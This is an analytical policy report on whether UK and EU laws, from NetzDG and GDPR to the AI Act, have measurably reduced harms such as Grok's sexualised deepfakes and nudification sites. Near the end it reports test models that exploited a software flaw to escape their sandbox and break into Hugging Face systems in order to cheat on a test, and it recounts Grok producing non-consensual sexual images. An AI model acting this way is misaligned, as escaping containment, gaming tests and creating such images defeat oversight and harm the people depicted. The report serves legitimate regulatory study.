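The dates alone don't show which of these pressures made X act, and any one of them might have been enough. X faced a possible fine from Ofcom, but it was also getting terrible publicity, two countries had blocked Grok, and X would have lost new users immediately if the app stores had removed it.

The scope of the change is better evidence that the law mattered. X said Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Because bad publicity crosses borders, a company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to vary the restriction with each country's law. It is quite possible, though, that publicity determined the timing of X's decision and the law determined which countries it covered.

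British law is more likely to have contributed to the change than the EU's formal case, which the Commission opened 11 days after X announced the main restriction. The Commission's earlier order to keep documents may have led X to expect a case. The new British offence of creating a fake intimate image did not apply until February, so it cannot explain the change unless X was preparing for it. Sharing such an image was already a crime.

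Tests by Reuters do not clearly show whether the restriction worked. In mid-January, its reporters uploaded ordinary photographs of themselves and their colleagues to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised versions, in many cases telling it that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In a second round at the end of the month, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%). With so few requests, a drop of that size could easily be chance.

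In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated Reuters' finding that Grok still made such images. The article gives no date for the tests, but they are probably the January ones, so the finding is not reliable evidence about Grok in the autumn.

Reuters also found that the Grok account was publicly posting far fewer sexualised images than before. So the harm seems to have fallen in public posts but continued elsewhere, which is close to where Ofcom's powers end. The Online Safety Act covers what users share on X, but Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

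One would expect this pattern if British law had caused the change, but also if embarrassment had, since the public posts were the ones journalists could see. Repeating the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample a month or two later, using the same method, would have shown how much the number of public images fell. There seems to be no such estimate.

A fall in public posts would still have helped the victims, because a fake nude that appears under a woman's own photograph, where her friends and employer can see it, probably harms her more than one that stays on a stranger's phone. But some users may have moved from the public account to the private chatbot and then shared the images elsewhere.

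### The investigations eleven months later

None of the British or EU investigations has produced a published finding about Grok. Ofcom's case is still open, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026, updated 14 October) says the remaining case is about illegal content, including non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom has dropped the questions about protecting children from legal pornography for now. If it concludes that X probably broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before it can impose a fine.

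The investigation has led to one documented fix, unrelated to Grok. Ofcom found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes see pornography on X, and X changed its systems as soon as Ofcom raised this. This fix of a specific fault is much the same kind of evidence as AISI's tests of ChatGPT and Claude provide. It shows that X changed its behaviour, but not whether fewer children saw the material, because nobody counted how many had seen it before or after the change.

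The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act whether X assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok's functions in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Act already required X to publish a yearly assessment of the risks from its service. Vergnolle read X's three reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One listed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission's case was still pending on 3 December.

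Vergnolle uses this history to question whether Europe needed a new ban. If X had assessed Grok honestly and acted on the result, the older Digital Services Act might have prevented the images. This argument is persuasive about X, but the Act's strictest duties apply to very large platforms, not to small websites that exist only to undress people in photos.

The Information Commissioner is investigating whether X and xAI used people's personal data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards against harmful images. The investigation can therefore cover the standalone chatbot, which Ofcom cannot reach, but it does not appear to have led to a decision yet.

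### Child abuse images and British offences

The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, has the longest British data series on AI-generated abuse material, but its published figures do not all use the same unit.

| Year | What the charity found | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51 reports containing AI-generated abuse images | None; making or sharing a realistic one was already an offence |
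| 2024 | 245 such reports; 13 AI-generated videos | Sharing a fake intimate image of an adult becomes an offence in England and Wales (31 January) |
| 2025 | 3,440 AI-generated videos | The government proposes an offence of possessing or supplying AI tools built to make child abuse images (February) |
| 2026 | No full-year figure yet | Creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking for one, becomes an offence (6 February) |

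The figures rise steeply and do not fall after any of these dates, but they are a poor test of the new offences. Two of the offences protect adults, while the charity counts images of children. The proposed offence for AI tools was not yet law in 2025, so it could not have led to prosecutions that year. Making a realistic AI image of child abuse was illegal throughout the period, so the table has no figures from before it was illegal to compare with.

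The numbers also mix counts of reports and videos. A report is usually a web page, which may hold one image or thousands, so the 245 reports of 2024 can't be compared with the 3,440 videos of 2025 to show a trend. The rise in videos from 13 to 3,440 is a like-for-like comparison, but much of it probably reflects better video generators, since convincing AI video was hard to make in early 2024.

The charity finds material from all over the world, and British websites host very little of it. If British offenders made 5% of the 3,440 videos and a new law stopped all of those offenders, the total would fall by 172. One active offender abroad could replace those videos in a few weeks. To see an effect of British law, an evaluator would need the number of AI images found on the devices of people arrested in Britain, or the number of British children whom analysts recognised in them. The police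 do not regularly publish either figure.

The series establishes that a criminal law against making the images was not enough to prevent rapid growth once the tools became cheap, though the growth might have been faster without the law.

### Nudification sites before the ban

Several authorities had acted against "nudification" sites before the EU banned them. On 3 October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered Clothoff, one of the best known, to stop processing Italians' personal data (MLex, *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data*, 2025). In Britain, Ofcom had fined a nudification site by January 2026, but for inadequate age checks rather than for making nude images of people without their consent (Ofcom, 2026).

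Ofcom also says some high-risk sites are no longer available from UK IP addresses. This could reduce harm, but Ofcom gives no figures for visits before and after the change, and users can get around a block with a VPN or switch to another site.

The Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) studied ten other sites in November 2025 and notes that many more were online. It found that Google's first results led to pages that listed and promoted these sites. Most of the ten offered a few free images and then charged for more. A drop in visits to one site could therefore mean that its customers had moved to another.

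Similarly, Shultz reports that after authorities and hosts closed several large collections of fake pornography, the trade moved to less visible places. Daily activity on a 4chan message board where people requested fakes nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, until the board closed in May. Some of that growth might have happened anyway as the tools improved, but the shift is still a good reason to measure the whole market, not just the sites a regulator has closed.

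### The first days of the EU's ban

The EU's ban on systems that make such images has applied only since 2 December 2026, so any effect on the number of victims is not yet visible. The first figures are useful mainly as a baseline.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their 38 million visits worldwide. The one site that had apparently gone offline was subject to Estonian law, according to *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

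Mantzarlis also tried ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who does not exist, to avoid undressing a real one. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began processing the image without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. Most sites' main safeguard is a box that the user ticks to confirm consent. The test cannot prove that the sites would have treated a real woman's photograph the same way, since they could in principle check uploads against photographs of real people, but it seems very unlikely that they do. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators should be able to test with real photographs donated for the purpose.

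The nine sites were still open at lunchtime on the ban's first day, which is too early to conclude that the ban has failed. But the operators had several months' notice, and nearly all of them evidently decided to carry on, as the deterrence theory predicts for companies that see little chance of a penalty. They had particularly good reason to doubt they would be penalised in Austria, which had not named an authority to enforce the ban, according to a press release from its Green party, Grüne (2026).

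The Commission has started with companies it can reach more easily. It has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of these tools, NewsIreland.EU reports. This is sensible, because Mantzarlis found that the sites depend on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of them. At least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which is open-weight. So regulators may find it easier to cut the sites off from customers than from the technology.

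Visits are an imperfect measure of harm, because one visitor may make nothing while another makes fifty images of his classmates. But they are closer to the harm than a count of blocked websites, and monthly figures are available for both the EU and the rest of the world.

### Do countries with deepfake laws have fewer victims?

In a July 2026 audit by Shultz, members of parliament in EU countries with a specific law on deepfakes were no less exposed to fake pornography and similar material than those in countries without one. Shultz searched for 5,872 members of national parliaments in all 27 EU states on 160 websites known for such material. About one woman in 14 and one man in 500 appeared in it or had some association with it (138 women and nine men).

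Shultz attributes this to weak enforcement, not bad policy. The data fit that explanation but cannot confirm it. Some of the images may be older than the laws. Countries where politicians suffered most may also have been the first to legislate, which would hide a real benefit. And a French law has limited influence over someone abroad who makes a fake of a French politician and posts it on a foreign website. A second audit of the same politicians in 2027 would be much more informative, because it could compare the change in countries that had recently passed a law with the change elsewhere.

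"Exposure" also covers much more than fake nudes. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a related audit, searched for the 720 Members of the European Parliament and counted 50 as affected, including about one in six of the women. Only eight, all women, had a manipulated sexual image live on a site at the time. Twenty-two appeared on "gateway pages", which put a politician's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification tool. Thirty-seven had search results whose content might have gone or might never have existed. One person could fall into several groups. A gateway page is unpleasant for the politician, but an evaluator should count it separately from an actual fake.

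The audit of national parliaments shows one clear fall in exposure after legal action, but an American authority was responsible. Shortly before publication, the Manhattan District Attorney's office seized eight of the websites, which removed the exposure that Shultz had recorded for 19 politicians. Seizing a website does not delete copies that people have saved, and its search results can remain for some time. Google still returned 47 records from another seized site more than a month later.

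Shultz and colleagues report that new rules in the UK and the United States require platforms to remove these images within 48 hours. The EU has no such deadline. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The time from a victim's report to the image's removal is easy to measure and matters directly to the victim, so it may become one of the better tests of British law. For that test, Ofcom would have to publish removal times from both before and after the deadline took effect.

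### Labels on AI-generated media

The AI Act's rules on visible labels and machine-readable marks are meant to prevent deception, and most of them have applied since August 2026. But no one has published a count of people in the EU deceived by unlabelled AI media, either before or after that month.

Scam advertising is the closest thing to a measured example. On 3 December, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect its users from scam advertisements. Millions of deceptive advertisements were displayed billions of times in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Some used AI to make it look as though a public figure had profited from an investment. The Commission does not give AI's share of the advertisements or of the money people lost, so evaluators cannot use these figures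 as a baseline for the labelling rules.

The scams also show a weakness in the rules, because a fraudster who invents a politician's endorsement won't label it as fake. The mark that the generator adds automatically is more promising, but it helps only if it survives and somebody acts on it. Suppose 70% of fraudulent AI videos come from generators that add a mark, half of those marks survive editing and uploading, and the platform detects and displays 80% of the surviving marks. Viewers would see a warning on 28% of the videos (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8). Some would ignore it, and others might trust the remaining 72% more because those videos carried no warning.

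Researchers could start by estimating the real values of these three percentages, using test videos made with popular tools and posted on the main platforms. To measure harm, the EU would also need fraud records that note whether the criminal used AI, and surveys that test whether people can tell real media from fake.

### Practices banned since February 2025

The AI Act's first eight bans provide almost no evidence about whether AI harm has fallen, even though they have been in force for 22 months, longer than any of the Act's other main rules.

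The EU bans employers from using AI to read workers' emotions from biometric data such as their face or voice, except for medical or safety purposes. To find out whether the ban worked, an evaluator would need to know how many employees such systems monitored before it took effect in February 2025 and how many they monitor now. No official data series gives either number. A reliable survey of European employers in 2024 would have helped, but it is too late to run one.

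The suppliers' behaviour would be easier to study. A researcher could compare old and new versions of their websites to see whether they had stopped selling these features in the EU. This comparison would miss customers who kept an older product, and any employer who replaced voice-analysis software with a program that looks for signs of anger in workers' emails. The ban does not cover such programs, because written text is not biometric data, so the switch might leave workers no better off.

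Older laws make it hard to identify any effect from some of the other bans. Before the AI Act's ban on scraping faces in bulk took effect, Italian and Dutch data protection authorities had already fined the American company Clearview AI for doing it. If this kind of scraping declined after the ban, those fines could be the reason.

The bans may also have deterred companies from building some products. If a start-up dropped its plan for an emotion-reading camera in 2023 after seeing the draft law, no count of complaints, fines or victims would show it. Those counts would look the same if hardly any company had wanted to sell the banned products, so they can't show whether the bans deterred anyone.

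## What have earlier technology laws achieved?

Most AI rules are too new to have had a measurable effect on harm, but researchers have had years to study some older technology laws. The strongest result comes from Germany, where a law on online hate speech probably reduced attacks on refugees. The evidence on European data protection law is more disputed. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT and New York City's rule on hiring software were aimed directly at AI, but researchers have learned more about how people get around these measures than about whether they protect anyone.

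### Germany's law on online hate

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required social media companies with more than 2 million registered users in Germany to remove hateful posts within 24 hours of a user reporting them. It relied on offences already in the criminal code. It became law in October 2017, and penalties began in January 2018. The maximum fine was €50 million, which the Counter Extremism Project describes as a penalty for "systemic failure to delete illegal content", so a company would not incur it for missing a single post.

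Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, tested whether the law reduced violence as well as online abuse. They reasoned that if hateful posts encourage attacks, the law should have made the most difference where many people had been reading such posts. Their study covers 2016 to 2019 and works like this:

1. They took 10,080 recorded incidents against refugees, ranging from damage to refugee homes to assault and arson, and assigned each to one of 4,466 municipalities.
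2. They estimated each municipality's exposure to online hate from the number of residents, per head of population, who used the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party that campaigned against refugees.
3. They compared the change in incidents after the law in municipalities with many such users with the change in municipalities with few.

After the law, incidents fell by about 1% more for each standard deviation of exposure (roughly the typical gap between a municipality and the average). More and less exposed municipalities had followed similar trends beforehand. The result also held after controlling for voting patterns, internet access, refugee numbers and other local differences.

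The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The 1% is a difference between places, not the fall in Germany as a whole. It also comes from a transformation of the counts, the inverse hyperbolic sine, which gives reliable percentages only when counts are large, and the average municipality had only about one incident every seven quarters. The estimated fall on the transformed scale is 0.009, compared with an average of 0.12 before the law, which suggests a proportional fall nearer 7%.

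To estimate the national effect, Jiménez Durán and colleagues combined the records of 21 other countries into a "synthetic Germany", weighting them so that its hate crime rate before the law matched Germany's. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the synthetic version. This supports the local result, but the figure is rough because countries record hate crime in very different ways.

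The study gives good reasons to doubt that the law merely coincided with a decline in attacks already under way after the refugee crisis of 2015 and 2016. Few new refugees were arriving by the spring of 2016, more than a year before the law, and a general decline should also have appeared in places with many AfD voters. But when the researchers separated AfD voters from AfD Facebook users, incidents fell only where there were more of the Facebook users.

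The law seems to have worked by making attacks harder to organise. The estimated effect was twice as large for incidents with several attackers as for those with one, although the number of attackers was available for only 9% of incidents. A national survey showed no sign that social media users had become friendlier towards refugees.

The study used software to score how offensive tweets about refugees were. Scores fell by 19% of the overall average among the quarter of users who had been most offensive before the law, and by 5% among followers of the AfD's Twitter account. The 5% figure is more trustworthy, because people chosen for unusually offensive tweets tend to score lower later even without a law. An earlier comparison with Austria, which Jiménez Durán and colleagues cite, found that the number of hateful tweets on migration and religion fell by about 2.5%.

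The law doesn't appear to have driven people off the platforms. The number of people using Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube in Germany rose by about 8% compared with use of Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia and with trends in other rich countries. The law could also lead cautious companies to delete lawful posts, but the study could not measure that. Müller and Schwarz, who co-wrote the study, conclude in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025) that moderation rules should be clear, narrow and based on existing laws.

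### Data protection and the missing apps

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required app developers to ask permission before using people's data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let customers see, correct and erase the data held about them. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the law made European apps less intrusive but sharply reduced the number of new ones.

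*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concludes that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using an economic model of the app market, it estimates that in the long run both app use and the benefit to consumers would be about a third lower than without the law.

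If these figures are right, the GDPR did a great deal of harm. But the study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of apps that the law did not affect. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google itself removed many of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Google had never removed old apps on that scale before.

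The timing partly supports the Oxford researchers. The store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied, and about half a million more by the end of April. The total then held steady for a month before another 750,000 apps disappeared between 19 May and October. Apple's App Store had no similar collapse, although the GDPR applied there too. It lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters before the law and about a tenth afterwards.

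Apple's store is an imperfect comparison. Apple charged developers $99 a year and had always removed outdated apps, so it probably had fewer neglected apps for a new law to drive out. Janßen and colleagues considered changes in Google's policies but judged that they came too early or too late to explain the losses. A clear-out of old apps explains the exits better than it explains the fall in new apps, though the Oxford researchers suggest that stricter reviews kept some new apps out.

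The same objection weakens the evidence for the GDPR's benefits. If Google was removing apps that mishandled personal data, the average app would have become less intrusive even without the GDPR. Even if the GDPR did make apps less intrusive, that would not prove that fewer people suffered fraud, blackmail or unwanted profiling.

### British rules for children

Britain's children's code, a set of design standards under data protection law, took full effect in September 2021. Under the code, online services that children are likely to use should collect little data from them and set privacy controls high by default. That summer, Instagram began to make younger teenagers' new accounts private by default, and YouTube turned off autoplay for teenagers.

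The timing suggests that the code helped, but American politicians were also pressuring the same companies. Both companies made these changes in many countries at once, so comparing British and American teenagers would not isolate the code's effect. To learn whether children were safer, a researcher would need data such as how many received messages from adult strangers before and after the changes, which the default settings alone don't show.

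The Online Safety Act's age checks are easier to observe. Since 25 July 2025, sites that carry pornography have had to check that visitors in the UK are adults, and anyone in the UK can open a site to see whether it does so. In the following months, visits to the largest sites from UK internet addresses fell, while there was a sharp rise in the use of VPNs, which make a visitor appear to be in another country.

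The number of visits to pornography sites is a poor guide to what children see. Suppose that after age checks begin, visits from British addresses fall from 100 to 65, but 20 of the missing 35 continue through a VPN. The true fall is then 15. If adults who did not want to upload identification account for 12 of those, children account for only three. But if most VPN users are adults, the checks could still have kept out a large share of the children who used to come across pornography by accident. An evaluation therefore has to ask children what they have seen, and many will be reluctant to say.

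### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT in the country. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data on a huge scale to train its models. The service was unavailable from 1 April and returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. The order, made under an existing law, got a response within a month, much faster than any step under the AI Act so far.

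Many Italians looked for a way around the block on ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with other EU countries. Searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on the first working day and about 21 points higher over the week, on Google's 0-to-100 scale of search interest. Use of Tor bridges, which hide a user's location and are hard to block, rose by about 9%, though ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

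TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reported a much larger figure, a 400% rise in VPN traffic from Italy, estimated by AtlasVPN, which sells VPNs. Bocconi University mentions reports of a 400% surge in downloads rather than traffic. None of these figures measures how many Italians kept using ChatGPT, since people search for VPNs without installing them and install them for other reasons.

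Estimates of the economic cost changed considerably as the research improved. Kreitmeir and Raschky reported in a 2023 paper that the output of Italian programmers fell by about 50% in the first two working days. That figure covers only software releases by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on GitHub, a site where people share code. Only about 2.4% of these programmers made a release on a given day, and that share fell by 1.2 percentage points. The paper's broader measures of output did not clearly change.

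*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) is a later version that replaced that paper. It used data on more than 36,000 programmers to compare those in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the suspension and the four after it.

| Group | Estimated effect of the suspension |
|---|---|
| All programmers | No significant change in overall output; about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or task) on a given day |
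| Less experienced programmers | About 8% more likely to produce something on a given day; project owners accepted more of their code |
| Experienced programmers | No significant change in overall output; some sign that they closed fewer issues |

The most likely explanation for the beginners' gain is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in early 2023 and beginners struggled to spot the mistakes. The study covers only four days of the suspension and treats anyone with a newer GitHub account as less experienced. It also doesn't measure the effect of losing all AI tools, because GitHub Copilot still worked. AI now does far more of a programmer's work, so a similar suspension today could be much more disruptive.

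It is unknown whether the suspension protected anyone's privacy. Bocconi University also questions whether it was proportionate, because it cut off every user in Italy to address how OpenAI handled data. A narrower order might have got the same answers from the company with less disruption to users.

### New York's rule on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and is one of the closest precedents for the AI Act's rules on CV-sorting software. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose among applicants must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

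The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. By an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. But the New York law only requires employers to publish the ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool that scores 0.5 without breaking this law.

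*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked how many employers published audit reports and notices to applicants. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had both.

The data do not show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law, because it may not have applied to all of them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies buy the same software. The law applies to the one that gives the software's score 51% of the weight in a decision and an interview 49%, but not to the one that reverses those percentages. Applicants and researchers can't tell which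 company is which.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". A missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided the law does not cover it, has never heard of the law, or is hiding its audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers of, say, warehouse staff.

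Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers had good reason to publish only favourable results. The maximum penalty for hiding an audit is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a bad audit could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8.

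Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The 116 audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

They also found that audits often lacked data on applicants' sex or ethnicity, which can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's. The tool also selects 15 of another 60 applicants, who did not state their sex. If all 60 were women, the tool selected 60 of 160 women, or 37.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.75. An audit that left out those 60 applicants would miss this problem even if its arithmetic were correct.

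The city did little to find breaches. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. When the state's auditors rang the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right department.

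The law did change some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the software. Human recruiters may be fairer or more biased than the software, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for them.

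### How the cases compare

| Measure | How clear was the duty? | How likely was detection? | Did behaviour change? | Did harm change? | What did it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's NetzDG | Clear: remove illegal posts that users report | High, as users could see the posts | Yes, tweets became less hateful | Probably, with slightly fewer attacks on refugees | No loss of users; loss of lawful speech unknown |
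| GDPR, for apps | Broad, with many duties | Low for most of the millions of apps | Yes, apps became less intrusive, but Google's policies may have contributed | Unknown | Perhaps many lost apps, but the number is disputed |
| UK children's code | Fairly broad standards | Moderate, as default settings are visible | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK age checks | Clear: check visitors' ages | High for large sites | Yes, but VPN use also rose | Unclear for children | Inconvenience and less privacy for adults |
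| Italy's ChatGPT suspension | Clear: one order to one company | Almost certain | Yes, OpenAI responded and some users sought ways around the block | Unknown | Little overall effect on programmers in the first week |
| New York's audit rule | Unclear about which tools it covered | Low | A little: few audits, and some employers dropped their tools | Unknown | Audit fees and lost use of some tools |

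Companies changed their behaviour most visibly where the law set a specific duty and people outside the company could see a breach. In Germany, any user could report a post, so the regulator did not have to find it. In New York, employers decided whether the law applied to them, and applicants could not check. The penalties also differed, at up to €50 million in Germany and $1,500 a day in New York, and this may explain part of the difference in behaviour.

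Only Germany's law, NetzDG, has good evidence of a change in harm, partly because Germany had good records. A foundation and a refugee charity were already listing attacks with exact locations, and about three-quarters of the entries came from police data. The children's code may have protected as many people as NetzDG did, but nobody had a comparable list of harms to children before the code took effect. These cases therefore show more about which laws researchers can evaluate than about which laws work best.

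### Does this carry over to AI?

The German result is a good reason to expect some parts of AI law to reduce harm. The EU's ban on systems that make fake nudes resembles NetzDG in that it forbids a specific output, the maximum fine is large, and an outsider can test whether a website still produces the images. But NetzDG applied to a few large companies that wanted to stay in Germany. The Commission's requests to Apple, Google and Meta make the ban more like NetzDG than pressure on small, easily replaced sites would.

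The AI Act's high-risk rules could have some of the same problems as New York's law. Some providers can judge their own products to be outside the high-risk class, much as a New York employer can decide that the law does not cover its tool. The EU's approach is better in one respect, because most of its duties fall on the company that makes the software. New York put the duty on employers, who usually rent the tool and cannot inspect how it works. An authority that checks one supplier of CV sorters could deal with a fault that affects hundreds of employers.

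The speed of AI development makes compliance and evaluation harder. New York requires an audit each year, but if a supplier replaces its model every four months, the audit describes the current model for at most a third of the year. The German researchers had seven quarters of data before the law and nine after it, and the duty to remove reported posts stayed much the same throughout. An AI developer might release half a dozen models in nine quarters, and each could be safer or less safe than the last for reasons unrelated to the law.

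AI models also have so many uses that their harms are hard to see. Readers can report a hateful post on Facebook, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, and that person may have asked for something harmful on purpose. A woman who discovers a fake nude of herself often cannot tell which model made it. Researchers would also struggle to repeat the German comparison between places with more and less exposure, because people everywhere use the same few models for many purposes, including homework and fraud.

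Fixing a fault in a general-purpose model is still efficient, because one change reaches every product built on it. But the developer may refuse to make the change. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 had little measurable effect on programmers' overall output. If the AI Office withdrew a leading model today, it might also disable hospital software, customer services and thousands of small companies' products. Developers know this, so they may doubt that the Office would ever use its strongest power. Smaller sanctions, such as a fine or an order to disable one function, are probably more credible threats and would do less damage to people who use the model harmlessly.

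## What limits the reach of UK and EU law over advanced AI?

The AI Office can threaten to take a model off the EU market, but this threat matters only to companies that want to sell there. Most developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, do want European customers, which gives the EU some influence over American and Chinese companies. It has less influence over models that are not yet on sale, and less still over copies that people have already downloaded. Enforcement also requires specialist staff and a willingness to enter disputes with the US government. In Britain, Parliament has not yet created most of the powers that officials would use.

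### Developers abroad

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. (The committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines government policy.) British officials can write to a laboratory in California, but they can't inspect it or compel its staff to answer.

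The AI Act's duties apply to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they developed it. A developer can avoid them by leaving the EU market, but it would lose its income there. If it makes a profit of $3 billion a year in the EU, it should accept any rule that costs less than that a year and leave if the rule costs more. If its UK profit is a fifth as large, the limit there is $600 million. A strict law is therefore more likely to drive developers out if the UK passes it alone than if the EU does.

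The EU and the UK have little legal control over a foreign model that its developer uses only internally. Such models matter more than they used to. AISI's two directors wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models. A model used for this work may never have a European customer, but if it escapes its developer's control, the first company it harms could still be European.

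Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law can apply directly to the work it does there. However, its American parent company could move that work abroad.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, including one called Sol, in a closed environment. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems. They did this to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

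The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption leaves researchers free to experiment, and it makes sense if a model in a laboratory can't hurt anyone outside. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the exemption made it unclear how the law applied to the break-in.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, by which the Act means trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. OpenAI had planned to keep its testing inside the laboratory, which weakens the argument that the exemption ended when the models reached the internet.

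The Commission has a better argument under Article 55 of the Act, which requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from the model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also applies its test of acceptable risk to development, so it covers the period before release.

OpenAI's lawyers could reply that Article 55 binds a company only as the provider of a model on the market, so the general exemption takes precedence. On that reading, a developer would have to account for the dangers of development when it prepared to sell the model, and would have no such duty for a model it never sold. On the broader reading, the duty to keep a model under control begins while the company is still building it. It will remain unclear which reading is right until the Commission decides a case and, probably, a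 court reviews the decision.

The incident also became public days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had responded with silence (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about their escaped models.

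Lawmakers could end the legal doubt by removing the exemption for the most capable models. But companies run these tests to find out how dangerous a model is, and some might run fewer if every test that went wrong could lead to a fine. A narrower rule on how to isolate a model during tests and how quickly to report an escape would discourage testing less.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with downloaded copies or switch them off, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards with some further training. The Commons committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models, and that these models will probably spread around the world because they are cheap and easy to access.

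An order to withdraw such a model stops official downloads but does not delete a single existing copy. Regulators can still act against several of the people and companies involved:

| Who | What a regulator could require after release | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stop offering the model, warn users about a fault, publish a safer version | Copies that people keep using |
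| Hosting website | Remove an illegal model's download page | Copies on other sites and private computers |
| Company that sells a product built on the model | Add filters, or withdraw the product | Sellers that hide or move abroad |
| Private user | Obey the ordinary criminal law, for example on fraud or abuse images | Misuse that nobody notices |

The third row matters most for harms that depend on a business. An operator that builds a "nudification" website on an open-weight model breaks the EU's new ban even if the model's developer has done nothing wrong. If one determined person could cause the harm, for example by using a model's help to make a biological weapon, acting after the model's release is probably too late.

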